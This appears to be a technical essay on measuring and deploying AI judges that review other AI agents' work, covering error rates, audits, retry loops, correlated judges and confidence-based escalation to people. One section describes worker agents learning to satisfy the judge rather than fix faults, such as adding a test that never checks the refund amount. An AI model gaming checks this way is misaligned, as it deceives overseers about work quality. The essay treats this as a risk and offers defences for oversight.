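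The correction can also produce negative rates, which are impossible. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* got negative estimates in three of four cases where one of the error rates was estimated from three labels. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the correction to estimate how often reviewers of scientific papers made similar comments. Its judge wrongly matched about 3% of dissimilar comments, so the corrected estimate was negative whenever the observed rate was below 3%, and the researchers set those estimates to zero.

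After the correction, small differences often can't be distinguished from zero either. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), a gap of 11 percentage points between two experimental conditions shrank to 3, with an interval from −15 to +20. Another AI model supplied the reference labels, so the interval doesn't account for any mistakes in them.

### How judges have compared with people

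*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) describes a striking failure by an AI judge on a Polish law exam. Three models sat the qualifying exam for the National Appeal Chamber, which decides public procurement disputes. Each model wrote a judgment on a case, and the official committee marked the papers out of 100. GPT-4o was then given the official criteria and the correct legal analysis, and marked the same papers.

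| Paper written by | Committee's mark | GPT-4o's mark |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 8 | 85 |

The pass mark was 50, so the judge would have passed all three papers that the committee failed. It also scored them within five points of each other, although the committee considered one far worse than the rest. The biggest gap was in the use of legal provisions, for which the committee gave every paper 0 out of 30 and GPT-4o gave every paper 28. Three papers is a very small sample, and GPT-4o is now an old model. Three false accepts out of three are statistically compatible with a true false-accept rate of 44%, but even that would be far too high for a judge that decides who passes.

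NatWest, a British bank, had better results with a judge for its customer-triage agent, which asks customers about a suspicious payment and sends them to the right team. *Helping Customers in Distress* (Atreya, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports that the yes-or-no ratings of the judge, GPT-4.1, matched those of the bank's experts 79% to 92% of the time on objective criteria such as factual accuracy and compliance. On empathy and customer frustration, agreement was only about 60%, compared with the 50% expected from tossing a coin. The bank reports neither the sample size for this check nor a figure corrected for chance agreement. The experts rated the agent favourably more than 75–80% of the time on several criteria, so a judge that always answered "yes" might also have reached the lower end of the 79% to 92% range.

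Judges are not reliable on every objective question. In the Polish exam, GPT-4o came close to the committee on style for two of the papers but failed on the law. The difference seems to be that NatWest's judge could check a stated date or amount against the conversation, while the exam required expertise that GPT-4o lacked or didn't apply.

Forum AI's results suggest that experts can supply some of what is missing. The company interviewed experts about how they reached their verdicts, wrote their reasoning into detailed standards, then revised the judge against labelled cases without changing the standards. On held-out cases, the judge's kappa with the experts was 0.79 for spotting bad news sources. Two coding agents that wrote their own criteria without seeing any labels reached 0.03 and 0.30, but they had only one round of revision and had to work out for themselves what a bad source was.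 Forum AI was also testing its own product. When the expert-guided judge rated how well sourced whole answers were, its correlation with the experts was only 0.37.

A judge can rank two systems correctly and still be of little use for sorting individual cases. The GPT-5.2 judge that Heerschap and colleagues tested preferred the same triage tool as the clinicians, but its scores for individual cases correlated only weakly with the clinicians' scores, at about 0.19 on average. The clinicians gave the better tool nearly full marks on many criteria, so their scores varied little, which may make the judge look worse than it is. Still, a team deciding which cases to send to a person needs a judge that agrees with clinicians on individual cases, not just on which tool is better.

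The measurement also has to cover the decision that takes effect, not only the judge's notes. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied their own company's agent for ordering food and drink. In 100 conversations, people confirmed 23 distinct defects and the automated gate flagged none. In a later set of 220 conversations, the judge noted a suspected bug in 125. Most of the notes described problems with the shopping cart or with confirming an order. The scoring form had no category for these, so nearly all of them ended up under "brand voice", and the gate didn't read the scores. The notes alone would have made the judge look fairly perceptive, and the gate's results alone might have led someone to buy a better model when the fault was in how the judge's findings were recorded and passed to the gate.

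### Order, length and self-preference

Judges can also respond to things unrelated to quality. Position bias means favouring an output because of where it appears, for example first in a pair. Length bias means favouring longer answers, and self-preference means favouring output from the judge's own model or model family. Karp and colleagues cite surveys concluding that using a larger model doesn't by itself remove position or length bias. Zhang and colleagues point out that researchers have studied all three biases extensively, but that far less is known about how many real defects a judge misses in live use.

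The effects vary enough that a team should test its own judge. The judge that Heerschap and colleagues used was harsher than the clinicians on both tools, by 1.2 points on the six-point scale for the tool with longer outputs and 0.4 for the other. Length bias would have the opposite effect, though the two tools differed in many other ways. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* found its judge slightly stricter with output from the judge's own vendor, but on only 14 items.

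Self-preference is especially easy to misdiagnose. Fiedler measured how well Google's Gemma 4 judged biology answers from two other models. J was 0.53 for answers from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 but only 0.18 for answers from Gemma 3, an earlier model in the judge's own family. Mistral Large, a judge from a different company, showed a similar gap, with a J of 0.38 for Qwen 2.5 and 0.09 for Gemma 3. This makes it more likely that Gemma 3's biology mistakes were harder to spot than that Gemma 4's low score came from self-preference.

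A good test changes only one irrelevant feature. The team can swap the order of two outputs, or lengthen the description of a code change without changing the code, and count how often the verdict changes. To test for self-preference, the team can have judges from two companies review the same work from several worker models and check whether each judge is unusually lenient towards its own company's models. When a judge accepts or rejects one output at a time, order matters less than how the worker presents its work. Khullar and colleagues found that it also matters whether the judge rates the work in the conversation that produced it.

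### Checking the judge after launch

Once the judge is running, nobody labels most of its cases, so the team has to keep auditing a sample of them. The sample should include rejected work as well as accepted work, so the team can see what the judge blocks needlessly. Suppose the judge handles 1,000 changes in a month and people audit 200 of them, with these invented results.

| Judge's verdict | Changes | Audited | Wrong verdicts in the audit | Estimated wrong verdicts in total |
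|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 900 | 150 | 3 | 18 |
| Rejected | 100 | 50 | 10 | 20 |

The audit covered one in six accepted changes but half of the rejected ones, so each bad change it found has to be weighted by six if it was accepted and by two if it was rejected. The 3 bad changes found among the accepted ones represent an estimated 18, and the 40 found among the rejected ones represent an estimated 80. This makes the false accept rate 18 of 98, or 18%. Without the weights, it would be 3 of 43, or 7%.

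How to divide an audit sample depends on the audit's purpose. Choi and colleagues simulated audits that grouped GPT-5.5's answers by how confident the model was. With 200 labels, sampling each group in proportion to its size estimated the model's overall accuracy with a typical error of 2.5 percentage points, compared with 4.6 when every group got the same number of labels. Roughly proportional sampling therefore suits a team that wants to know the overall quality of its work, but a team worried about good work being blocked needs extra cases from the small rejected pile.

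Audits of accepted work often find no errors. The rule of three then gives an upper limit on the share of accepted changes that are bad. If that share is p, the chance of finding no bad changes in n random cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving gives p of about 3/n. So if an audit of 300 cases finds no errors, we can be 95% confident that at most about 1% of accepted changes are bad. This assumes that the sample was random and that the auditors would have noticed a bad change.

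The 1% limit applies to the share of accepted changes that are bad, and the false accept rate can be much higher. If 50 of 1,000 changes are bad and the judge accepts nearly all the good ones, it could also accept nine of the bad ones, a false accept rate of 18%, and still meet the limit.

Planted errors measure the false accept rate more directly. An engineer takes finished changes known to be good, deliberately breaks them, for example by removing a permission check, and puts them in the judge's queue among the real submissions. A fixed rule has to stop them from being merged. Because the engineer already knows these changes are bad, a hundred of them can give an estimate about as precise as a range of 13% to 29%, without anyone searching a thousand real changes for bad ones.

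Planted errors can be easier to find than real ones. Zhang and colleagues found that their judge was best at catching faults visible in a single reply, such as an invented statistic or the wrong language, and worst at catching faults that depended on several turns, such as losing track of which order the customer had just confirmed. Planting only single-reply faults would have made the judge look much better than it was. The team should model its planted errors on defects that audits and users have found, and compare how well the judge catches planted and real errors. The planted errors are too easy if the judge catches 90% of them but audits keep finding bad work that it accepted.

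The team should also measure again whenever it changes the judge's model or instructions, the worker's model, or the kind of work being judged. A change of worker is the easiest to overlook because the judge stays the same. But the gap Fiedler found in biology came entirely from which model's answers the judge was reading. When he compared the two models using one set of error rates for both, the worse model came out ahead with high confidence.

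The pass rate can't reveal this kind of drift. Suppose the judge with 30% false accepts and 10% false rejects starts passing 76% of outputs instead of 70%. If its error rates haven't changed, the share of good work has risen from 67% to 77%. But if the work is no better, the false accept rate has risen from 30% to 48%. Finding out which happened requires new labels or planted errors.

After changing the judge, the team should run the old and new versions on the same labelled cases and look at the verdicts that differ. Suppose the old version missed 20 of 100 bad cases and the new one missed 13, catching nine that the old one missed but missing two that the old one caught. If the two versions were equally good at catching bad cases, a split at least this uneven would happen by chance about 7% of the time, so the result is encouraging but not conclusive. The two new misses are worth checking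 either way, because they may share a cause.

A test set also becomes less useful over time, because the real work changes and because engineers fit the judge more closely to the test cases each time they adjust it in response to the results. Forum AI aims to keep about 65% of its test questions fixed so that results stay comparable, and replaces the rest as the subject changes. A software team can take replacements from the monthly audit, since those cases already have labels.

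## What happens when the judge is often wrong

A team may have to rely on a judge that makes many mistakes because no better one is available. Suppose the team finds that its judge accepts 20% of bad outputs and rejects 10% of good ones. The harm from these mistakes depends on the work the judge receives and what happens after its verdict.

### The same judge in two queues

The table shows what this invented judge does with 1,000 outputs from each of two queues. In the routine queue, the worker upgrades libraries and gets 70% of the changes right. In the difficult queue, it attempts hard bug fixes and gets 10% right.

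| | Routine queue | Difficult queue |
|---|---|---|
| Good outputs accepted | 630 | 90 |
| Bad outputs accepted | 60 | 180 |
| Good outputs rejected | 70 | 10 |
| Bad outputs rejected | 240 | 720 |
| Pass precision | 91% | 33% |

The judge's error rates are the same in both queues, but two out of three outputs it accepts from the difficult queue are bad. This is because the difficult queue contains three times as many bad outputs and far fewer good ones.

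The judge is still useful as a filter in the difficult queue. It cuts 1,000 outputs to 270 and keeps 90 of the 100 good ones, so a person reviewing the outputs it accepts finds that one in three is good, compared with one in ten in the full queue. The judge is misleading only if someone treats its acceptance as the final decision. Open mathematics problems are a similar queue. One AI verifier passed 212 candidate solutions to such problems, and it would be a mistake to count them all as solved.

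*Odds Law* (2026) gives a quick way to do this calculation. The odds that an accepted output is good are the odds before review, multiplied by the share of good outputs the judge accepts and divided by the share of bad ones it accepts. For this judge the multiplier is 0.9 / 0.2 = 4.5. In the difficult queue the odds start at 1 to 9 and end at 1 to 2. Reaching 90% pass precision there would require a multiplier of 81, or a false accept rate of about 1%. Few teams can improve a judge that much, so improving the worker or having a person read the accepted outputs is often more realistic.

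This judge would pass 20% of outputs even if all of them were bad, so its 27% pass rate in the difficult queue suggests that most of what it passes is bad. Teams can address this by estimating pass precision separately for each queue and letting the judge decide alone only where that precision is high. They need to label cases from every queue, because the judge's error rates can also differ between queues. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) found that an AI judge of software patches was more lenient on easy issues.

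False rejects are harder to notice than false accepts. A bad change that the judge accepts may break something, and then somebody complains. When the judge rejects a good change, the worker tries again or the task disappears from the queue, and either looks like normal operation. In the routine queue, 23% of the rejected outputs are good, but the team won't find this out unless it audits them.

When an agent has only one attempt per task, false rejects can cancel out the benefit of having a judge. Iyengar analysed a coding agent's attempts at 492 real software issues. Without a judge, a single attempt resolved 32.5% of them. When an AI judge had to approve the patch first, the figure fell to 25.1%, because the judge rejected some correct patches and the agent couldn't try again. This comparison counts rejected and wrong patches as equally bad, so it leaves out the benefit of stopping wrong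 patches. It is still a good reason to set the judge's strictness according to the number of attempts. Iyengar's method for choosing a threshold used no judge for one attempt, a lenient judge for two and a stricter one for four or more.

### Retry loops

If the worker can resubmit, a false rejection usually just means another attempt. According to *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026), rejecting correct answers then reduces throughput rather than precision. But resubmitting also gives bad work more chances to be accepted.

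If the worker can't solve a task at all, the judge still has a 20% chance of accepting each attempt. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one false accept in ten is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. The chance would be 49% with the three rounds that Anthropic's grader allows by default, and 99% with its maximum of 20.

The worker now retries everything in the routine queue until the judge accepts it, up to ten times. For simplicity, we assume the worker always solves 700 of the tasks and never solves the other 300. We round the numbers to whole tasks.

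| Attempt on which the judge accepted | Good outputs | Bad outputs | Pass precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 630 | 60 | 91% |
| 2 | 63 | 48 | 57% |
| 3 | 6 | 38 | 14% |
| 4 to 10 | 1 | 121 | Under 1% |
| All ten | 700 | 268 | 72% |

The pass rate rises from 69% to 97%, but pass precision falls from 91% to 72%. Most of the good work passes on the first attempt, so almost none of the work left for later attempts is good.

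This happens only because the tasks differ in difficulty. If the worker had a 10% chance on every attempt at every task, pass precision would stay at 33% however many attempts it made. The chance of ending with a good accepted output would rise from 9% on a single attempt towards 33%, and the chance of a bad one from 18% towards 67%. Iyengar proves that, in general, success under an imperfect judge can't exceed the judge's pass precision, however many attempts the worker makes.

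Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, were early to show this ceiling in practice. At the time, some people hoped that a weak model could match a strong one by generating solutions until one passed the tests. Stroebl and colleagues had models solve short programming problems from two benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, using each benchmark's original tests as the judge. They then checked the accepted solutions with a much more thorough set of tests. For several weaker models, even the solutions that passed the original tests were right less often than GPT-4o's first attempts, so no number of retries could close the gap.

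Stroebl and colleagues also asked how many attempts are worth making if a wrong solution does harm. When a wrong solution did four times as much harm as a right one did good, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models compared, even if computing was free. When the harm was great enough, it was best not to try at all. As in the table, this was because the problems were mostly either easy or very hard, and solutions that passed were more often wrong on the hard ones. The models are now old and the problems were small. For some models, the damage from extra attempts also built up much more slowly, and the researchers could not explain why.

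Iyengar's newer results, which cover 26 models and several kinds of judge, are compatible with Stroebl and colleagues' finding that weaker models had more wrong solutions among those that passed. Iyengar found that a stronger model's wrong solutions were more likely to pass HumanEval's tests, with a rate of 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, an old and weak model, and 31% for GPT-4o. Stroebl and colleagues measured wrong solutions as a share of everything accepted, while Iyengar measured the share of wrong solutions that were accepted (the false accept rate). Suppose the weak model gets 10% of 1,000 problems right, the strong one gets 90%, and the tests reject no correct solutions. The weak model then has 100 good and about 14 bad solutions accepted, so 12% of its accepted solutions are bad. The strong model has 900 good and 31 bad solutions accepted, so only 3% are bad, because it produces far fewer wrong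 solutions in the first place.

The number of attempts is a warning sign. In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) had a model answer mathematics problems up to eight times each and checked only whether the final answer matched the official one. Three people with mathematics doctorates then reviewed 100 accepted solutions from each of three groups, without knowing which group each came from.

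| Attempts needed to get both an accepted and a rejected answer | Accepted solutions that the mathematicians found wrong |
|---|---|
| 2 | 28% |
| 3 to 4 | 35% |
| 5 to 8 | 49% |

Two AI judges reviewed larger samples from the same groups and found the same trend, but they found faults far less often. In the last group, one judged 24% of solutions wrong and the other 13%. Another AI judge added after a long retry loop may therefore miss many of the faults. But only one mathematician read each solution, so some of the disagreement may come from how strict that person was.

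The simplest remedy is to limit the attempts and record how many each accepted output took. In the example of the 1,000 routine tasks, stopping after two attempts would keep 693 of the 700 good outputs and let through 108 bad ones instead of 268. The limit loses a larger share of good outputs when the worker solves a task only occasionally. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, two attempts produce a good accepted output 16% of the time, about half as often as unlimited attempts would. A team that needs those successes can allow more attempts but treat late acceptances as unconfirmed.

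Letting the worker give up also helps. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes a test of four models on 50 tasks in which one model submitted work in every trial and solved only 44% of them. A worker like that will keep submitting work on tasks it can't solve until the judge wrongly accepts something. However, a worker that is allowed to give up may do so on tasks it could have solved.

### Why a second judge helps less than expected

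A common response to a weak judge is to add another and require both to accept. If each has a 20% false accept rate and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of bad outputs. But judges tend to miss the same things. With a correlation of 0.5 between their mistakes, the share that both miss is

0.2² + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.12,

or 12%. A correlation of 0 means the mistakes are unrelated, and 1 means the judges make exactly the same ones.

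Requiring two acceptances also blocks more good work. The false reject rate rises from 10% to 19% if the judges' mistakes are independent, or to 14.5% if their correlation is 0.5. In the routine queue, when the mistakes are correlated, the second judge stops 24 more bad outputs and about 30 more good ones. Pass precision rises from 91% to 94%. A second judge may be worth adding for changes to a payment system but probably not for changes that are easy to undo.

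*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers that 71 models on one leaderboard gave to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with about 13% at random.

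Kim and colleagues then looked at what makes models err alike. Models from the same company agreed more on wrong answers, by two percentage points on the first leaderboard and seven on the second. More accurate models also agreed more on their wrong answers, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark the others, they overestimated the accuracy of models less accurate than the marker, because a wrong answer was marked right whenever the marker had made the same mistake.

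In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025), nine AI judges marked written answers from 39 models, using only their own knowledge. The researchers also measured how much each judge's mistakes overlapped with each model's on multiple-choice versions of the same questions, after allowing for chance. Judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes were more like their own, with an average correlation of 0.84. This was partly because those models were also more accurate, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after accounting for accuracy. One judge from Alibaba's Qwen family marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model was ten percentage points more accurate on the multiple-choice version.

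In a separate comparison of 130 models, Goel and colleagues found that the mistakes of models from different developers became more alike as the models became more capable. If that continues, adding a judge from another company will help less over time.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested this with recent models in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose the better of two responses, and were right 91% to 93% of the time. The average correlation between their mistakes was 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Across all the frontier models (the most capable ones) in the study, the correlation was 0.42 for pairs from different companies and 0.40 for pairs of Google's Gemini models. About 11% of bad outputs would get past both of the invented judges at the first correlation and about 10% at the second, so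 switching companies would have gained nothing.

Pairing a frontier model with a smaller open-weight model, one that anyone can download, looked more promising. The correlation was only 0.07, at which the invented judges would both miss about 5%. But the open-weight models were wrong on about a third of the pairs, and a judge that is wrong that often disputes many correct verdicts. On one of the two test sets, a majority vote of the three frontier models from different companies was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for a mixed panel of 11. On the other set, the mixed panel did better, at 71.3% to 68.0%. Neither set involved agents' work, and the comparison used only 400 pairs of responses from one and 300 from the other.

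Larger panels have the same problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide how one sentence relates to another, for example whether the first implies the second. A standard formula converts a panel of k judges with average correlation r into an equivalent number of independent ones:

k / (1 + (k − 1) × r).

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 between them are equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, and when they were unanimous they were right 91% of the time. The panel did worse than its best single member on two of the three test sets and at most 0.2 percentage points better on the third. Giving more weight to the better judges closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and nine independent judges.

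Kohli's test may exaggerate the problem for code review, because bugs are often less ambiguous than the items in the test. The right answer to each item was the majority opinion of 100 people, and people disagreed on many of the items, so some of the shared "mistakes" may have been reasonable readings.

Whether extra votes help also depends on the task. Iyengar took the majority vote of nine calls, each to one of eight AI judges picked at random. On difficult science questions, this raised the share of tasks that ended with a correct answer by up to 4.8 percentage points compared with a single call. On competition mathematics it made almost no difference, because a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. With voting, 5% more wrong answers were accepted there, but only 3% more right ones. Extra votes raise pass precision only when they increase acceptance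 of good work proportionally more than acceptance of bad work.

If judges almost always agree but audits keep finding bad work that they all passed, the judges probably share a blind spot. A team can measure this by running two judges on 100 outputs known to be bad and counting how many both miss. If both miss 12, the 95% interval for the shared miss rate is about 7% to 20%, which rules out the 4% that independent judges would miss. The bad outputs should come from the worker being judged because, as *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades* points out, a judge can be excellent at catching random errors and still miss the ones its worker tends to make.

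The best second judge is then the one that catches what the first one misses, whichever company made it. A model from a different family is worth trying because it takes little effort, but the 2026 results give no reason to assume that its mistakes will be independent. A different kind of check has a better chance of catching what the first judge misses. In a case from *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (2026), a program passed every test in a benchmark but failed on a new input that an agent generated. The agent doesn't always need to know the correct result, because if a problem has only one right answer and two programs disagree on it, at least one of them is wrong. This approach requires computing to find such inputs and run the programs, and it catches only faults that show up when the code runs.

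### Work that pleases the judge

The retry calculations treated each attempt as independent, but most workers see why the judge rejected their last attempt. This usually helps the worker fix the fault, but the worker can also learn to fix only what the judge notices. Suppose the judge rejects a change to the online shop's refunds because it has no tests. The worker adds a test that runs the refund code but never checks the amount, and the judge accepts the change because it now has a test.

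A false accept rate measured on single submissions can therefore underestimate how often a judge accepts bad work from a worker that responds to feedback. *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops* (2026) makes this point about judges that are reliable on isolated cases, and proposes a rule for when to stop the loop. The rule keeps the expected share of bad outputs among the accepted ones below a limit the team chooses, even if the worker adapts aggressively.

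A team that trains its next worker on accepted outputs builds the judge's mistakes into that worker. Rao and colleagues trained a small Llama model on its own accepted and rejected answers to mathematics problems. With two attempts per problem, they collected about 5,200 training examples, and the model averaged 21.7 on five mathematics tests. With 16 attempts, they collected three times as many examples, which should have helped, but the model averaged 20.7. The difference is small, and wrong answers among the accepted ones may not be the only cause. Rao and colleagues also argue that training on answers the model finds only after many attempts is unstable, because those answers are so unlike its usual output.

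False accepts can rise even when the worker hasn't learned to please the judge. Iyengar compared wrong mathematics answers from a larger and a smaller Llama model, scored by 19 models trained to rate answers. At a fixed passing score, the larger model's wrong answers got through more often with 16 of the 19. The effect disappeared once Iyengar adjusted the passing score so that 90% of each Llama model's correct answers passed, because the larger model's answers scored higher whether they were right or wrong. For a judge that gives scores, resetting the passing score after a change of worker may be enough, but pass-or-fail tests have no passing score to reset.

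The sign to look for is a pass rate that rises while measures the worker gets no feedback from, such as audits or user complaints, don't improve. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes the same pattern as a score that keeps climbing after independently measured quality has peaked.

The remedy is to hide part of the checking from the worker. One judge can give the worker detailed feedback, while another uses its own tests to make the final decision and returns only the verdict. The worker then has less information to act on when it fails the hidden check, so some good attempts end there and a person has to find out why. Like a test set, the hidden check also becomes less reliable as engineers adjust the worker's instructions in response to its verdicts.

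### Errors that later tasks inherit

A bad output does more harm when other work depends on it. In the online shop, suppose a worker writes the function that decides whether a parcel has left the warehouse, and the function wrongly counts a parcel as gone once someone prints the label. The judge accepts it, and other workers build the cancel button, the refund email and the stock count on it. They all use the function as intended, so a judge that looks at one task at a time has no reason to reject their work.

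A judge that is accurate enough for separate changes can be too inaccurate for a long project. According to *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026), if each accepted step is wrong with probability q, a chain of n steps contains at least one wrong step with probability 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. In the routine queue, 8.7% of accepted outputs are bad, so a chain of ten has about a 60% chance of containing at least one. Lowering that chance to 10% would require reducing the share of accepted outputs that are bad to about 1%, which means cutting the judge's false accept rate from 20% to about 2%.

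The formula assumes, not always correctly, that the steps are independent and that any wrong step ruins the chain. A later worker may notice and repair an error, as Cursor's agents often did, and some errors never matter. But a worker building on a faulty base is more likely to fail. If its success rate fell from 70% to 10%, the pass precision of its outputs would fall from 91% to 33%, and the next worker would inherit even more errors.

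Several defects that appear together and involve the same earlier output are a sign of an inherited error. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes a single planning error that led to four visible defects. Fixing them one at a time would have left the planning error in place. A useful test is to correct the suspected cause, rerun the later tasks and see whether the other defects disappear.

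How far an error spreads also depends on how the agents are arranged. In a pipeline, where each agent works from the previous one's output, an error affects everything after it. Errors stay more local when agents share a system that records where each piece came from and whether anyone has confirmed it. A team that discovers the mistake in the parcel function can then find the three tasks that used it and redo only those. Keeping the record takes some storage and discipline, and it's of little use if workers copy code without noting its source.

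The record limits the repair work after someone finds the error. To find errors sooner, the team can check an output more thoroughly when many tasks depend on it, and test the assembled product at intervals instead of only at the end. In the shop, the team could print a label, leave the parcel in the warehouse and try to cancel the order before anyone builds the refund email. Other workers have to wait for the result or risk redoing their work, so it makes sense to reserve these checks for the few outputs that many later tasks will use.

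## Choosing which cases reach a person

In the routine queue, about 9% of the outputs the judge accepted were bad. Whether a person should also read the accepted outputs depends on how much damage a mistake does, how likely the person is to notice it, and how much the person's time costs.

### When a review is worth its cost

If nobody reviews an accepted output, the expected loss is the chance that the output is bad multiplied by the damage it would do. If a person reviews it, the team pays for the review and still suffers the damage from any errors the person misses. A review is therefore worth its cost when

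chance of error × chance that the person catches it × loss > cost of review.

Suppose a review costs $20, a bad change to the online shop costs $1,000, and the reviewer catches 80% of bad changes. The threshold is 20 / (0.8 × 1,000) = 0.025, so a change should go to a person if it has more than a 2.5% chance of being bad.

The threshold depends heavily on the other numbers. Even a 0.025% chance of error justifies a review if a bad change costs $100,000, but a review is never worth its cost if a bad change costs only $20. A reviewer who catches only 20% of bad changes raises the threshold from 2.5% to 10%, because each review then prevents less loss on average.

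The same rule works for rejected outputs. Here the error is a good output that the judge blocked, and the loss is the value of that output, or the cost of another attempt if the worker can try again. The rule doesn't account for good work that reviewers reject by mistake. It also assumes that a review always costs $20, although the cost is higher when the review displaces a more useful one.

On these numbers, a person should read everything the judge accepts from the routine queue, because 9% is well above 2.5%. The team can avoid this only if it can tell which accepted outputs are safer than the rest. The judge's own confidence is the obvious signal to try.

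### When the judge's confidence is wrong

A judge is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 99 of every 100 verdicts given with 99% confidence are correct. Suppose a judge is 99% confident in each of 1,000 acceptances. At a 1% chance of error, a $20 review would prevent only $8 of expected damage, so the team merges them all without review. If 10% are actually bad, reviewing all 1,000 would have cost $20,000 and prevented $80,000 of damage. If the judge is instead underconfident, and reports a 10% chance of error when the true chance is 1%, the team spends $20,000 on reviews that prevent only $8,000 of damage.

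AI judges tend to be overconfident. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) had GPT-4 choose the better of two chatbot answers. It agreed with the majority of people 72% of the time, and its confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 22 percentage points. If the whole gap was overconfidence, its average confidence was about 94%. Asking it to state its confidence as a number worked no better.

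A team can correct overconfidence by labelling some cases and checking how often verdicts with "99%" confidence are right. That only helps if right verdicts tend to get higher confidence than wrong ones. For GPT-4, a randomly chosen right verdict had higher confidence than a wrong one 64% of the time. For the much smaller Mistral-7B, the figure was 46%, slightly worse than chance, so no threshold on that score would have separated its right verdicts from its wrong ones.

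### How Trust or Escalate sets the threshold

Jung and colleagues developed a method for deciding when to trust an AI judge's choice between two texts. Researchers call this selective evaluation because the judge decides some cases and abstains on the rest.

The first step is to measure confidence better by simulating several human annotators. The judge sees five examples of one real person's preferences, then makes its choice. It repeats this with examples from four other people. Its confidence is the average probability that the five runs give to the winning text, so it falls when the simulated annotators disagree. This cut GPT-4's average calibration error from 22 points to just under 10. Imitating real people may explain little of the improvement, because the error was only 11 points when the researchers replaced the preferences in the examples with random ones.

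Next, the team needs a calibration set, a sample of cases that people have already judged. Jung and colleagues mostly used 500 cases. The team also chooses a target, such as 90% agreement with people, and an acceptable risk of missing it, such as 10%.

The method then looks for the lowest safe confidence threshold. It starts with a very strict one, such as 0.999, and counts how often the judge disagrees with people on the calibration cases above it. It uses that count to calculate an upper limit on the true rate of disagreement. It keeps lowering the threshold until this upper limit exceeds 10%, then goes back to the last threshold that passed.

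Suppose the judge decides 200 cases at one threshold and disagrees with people on 12 of them, or 6%. The upper limit is 8.8%, so the threshold passes. At a lower threshold, it decides 300 cases and disagrees on 27, or 9%, but the upper limit is 11.5%, so that threshold fails. A team that looked only at the observed rates would have chosen the lower threshold. When Jung and colleagues used only observed rates with GPT-4 on summaries, agreement reached the target in just 48% of 1,000 random splits of the data. When they used the upper limit and several judges, it reached the target in 91%.

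The last step is to arrange the judges in a cascade, from the cheapest to the strongest, each with its own confidence threshold. Mistral-7B judges every case first, GPT-3.5 judges the cases where Mistral-7B's confidence is too low, and GPT-4 judges those where GPT-3.5's confidence is also too low. If GPT-4 doesn't meet its threshold either, the case remains undecided, and a triage system would send it to a person.

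With a 90% target, the cascade decided 56% of the pairs of summaries, and the two cheaper models made more than half of those decisions. With an 85% target, it decided 63% of the pairs of chatbot answers. All three models are now old, but the method doesn't depend on which judges a team uses.

Simulating five annotators instead of one raised coverage on the chatbot answers by only 2.3 percentage points and made the cascade more than four times as expensive to run. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what happens to the undecided cases. If a person reviews each one for $20, the added coverage saves an average of 46 cents across all cases, which is probably more than the extra model calls cost per case.

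### What the guarantee covers

The judge is guaranteed to agree with people on at least the target share of the cases it decides, unless the team was unlucky with its calibration set. The chance of that is at most 10%, the limit the team chose. The guarantee has several limitations that matter for triage.

An AI judge can agree with people and still be wrong. Jung and colleagues counted the majority's preference as the right answer, or one person's preference when that was all they had. If people tend to prefer confident answers that are wrong, a judge that also prefers them is counted as correct.

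The guarantee also covers only the average across all decided cases, whereas the cost rule applies to each case. Verdicts just above the threshold are usually less reliable than the average, and mistakes may be concentrated in one kind of work. A disagreement about a typing error also counts as much as one about refunds.

A team that merges what the judge accepts should calibrate on acceptances alone, so that the guarantee limits the share of merged work that is bad. If rejections were included, accurate rejections could offset bad acceptances in the overall error rate. A strict target requires many labels. To be 90% confident that fewer than 2.5% of acceptances are bad, a team needs 91 labelled acceptances with no errors, or about 210 if two are bad.

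New cases also have to resemble the calibration set. Jung and colleagues tested one mismatch by calibrating on answers from some chatbots and judging answers from others. Agreement still reached the target more than 90% of the time. This is encouraging for a team that changes its worker. But a worker that learns what the judge rates highly could cause a larger shift, so the team still needs audits.

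The undecided cases may be hard for people too. On average, 90% of annotators agreed with the majority on the pairs that the cascade decided, compared with 82% on those it left undecided. A reviewer who catches 80% of errors in ordinary work may therefore catch a smaller share in the undecided cases, and some of these may need a second reviewer.

### Several candidates, or only part of a case

Some teams have a worker produce many versions of a patch and ask the judge to pick the best. The judge must spread its probability over all of them, which makes its confidence less informative. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, measured how often a stricter confidence threshold reduced agreement with people. For one judge choosing among summaries, this happened in 14% of threshold comparisons when there were five candidates and 34% when there were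 twenty. Chance would give about 50%.

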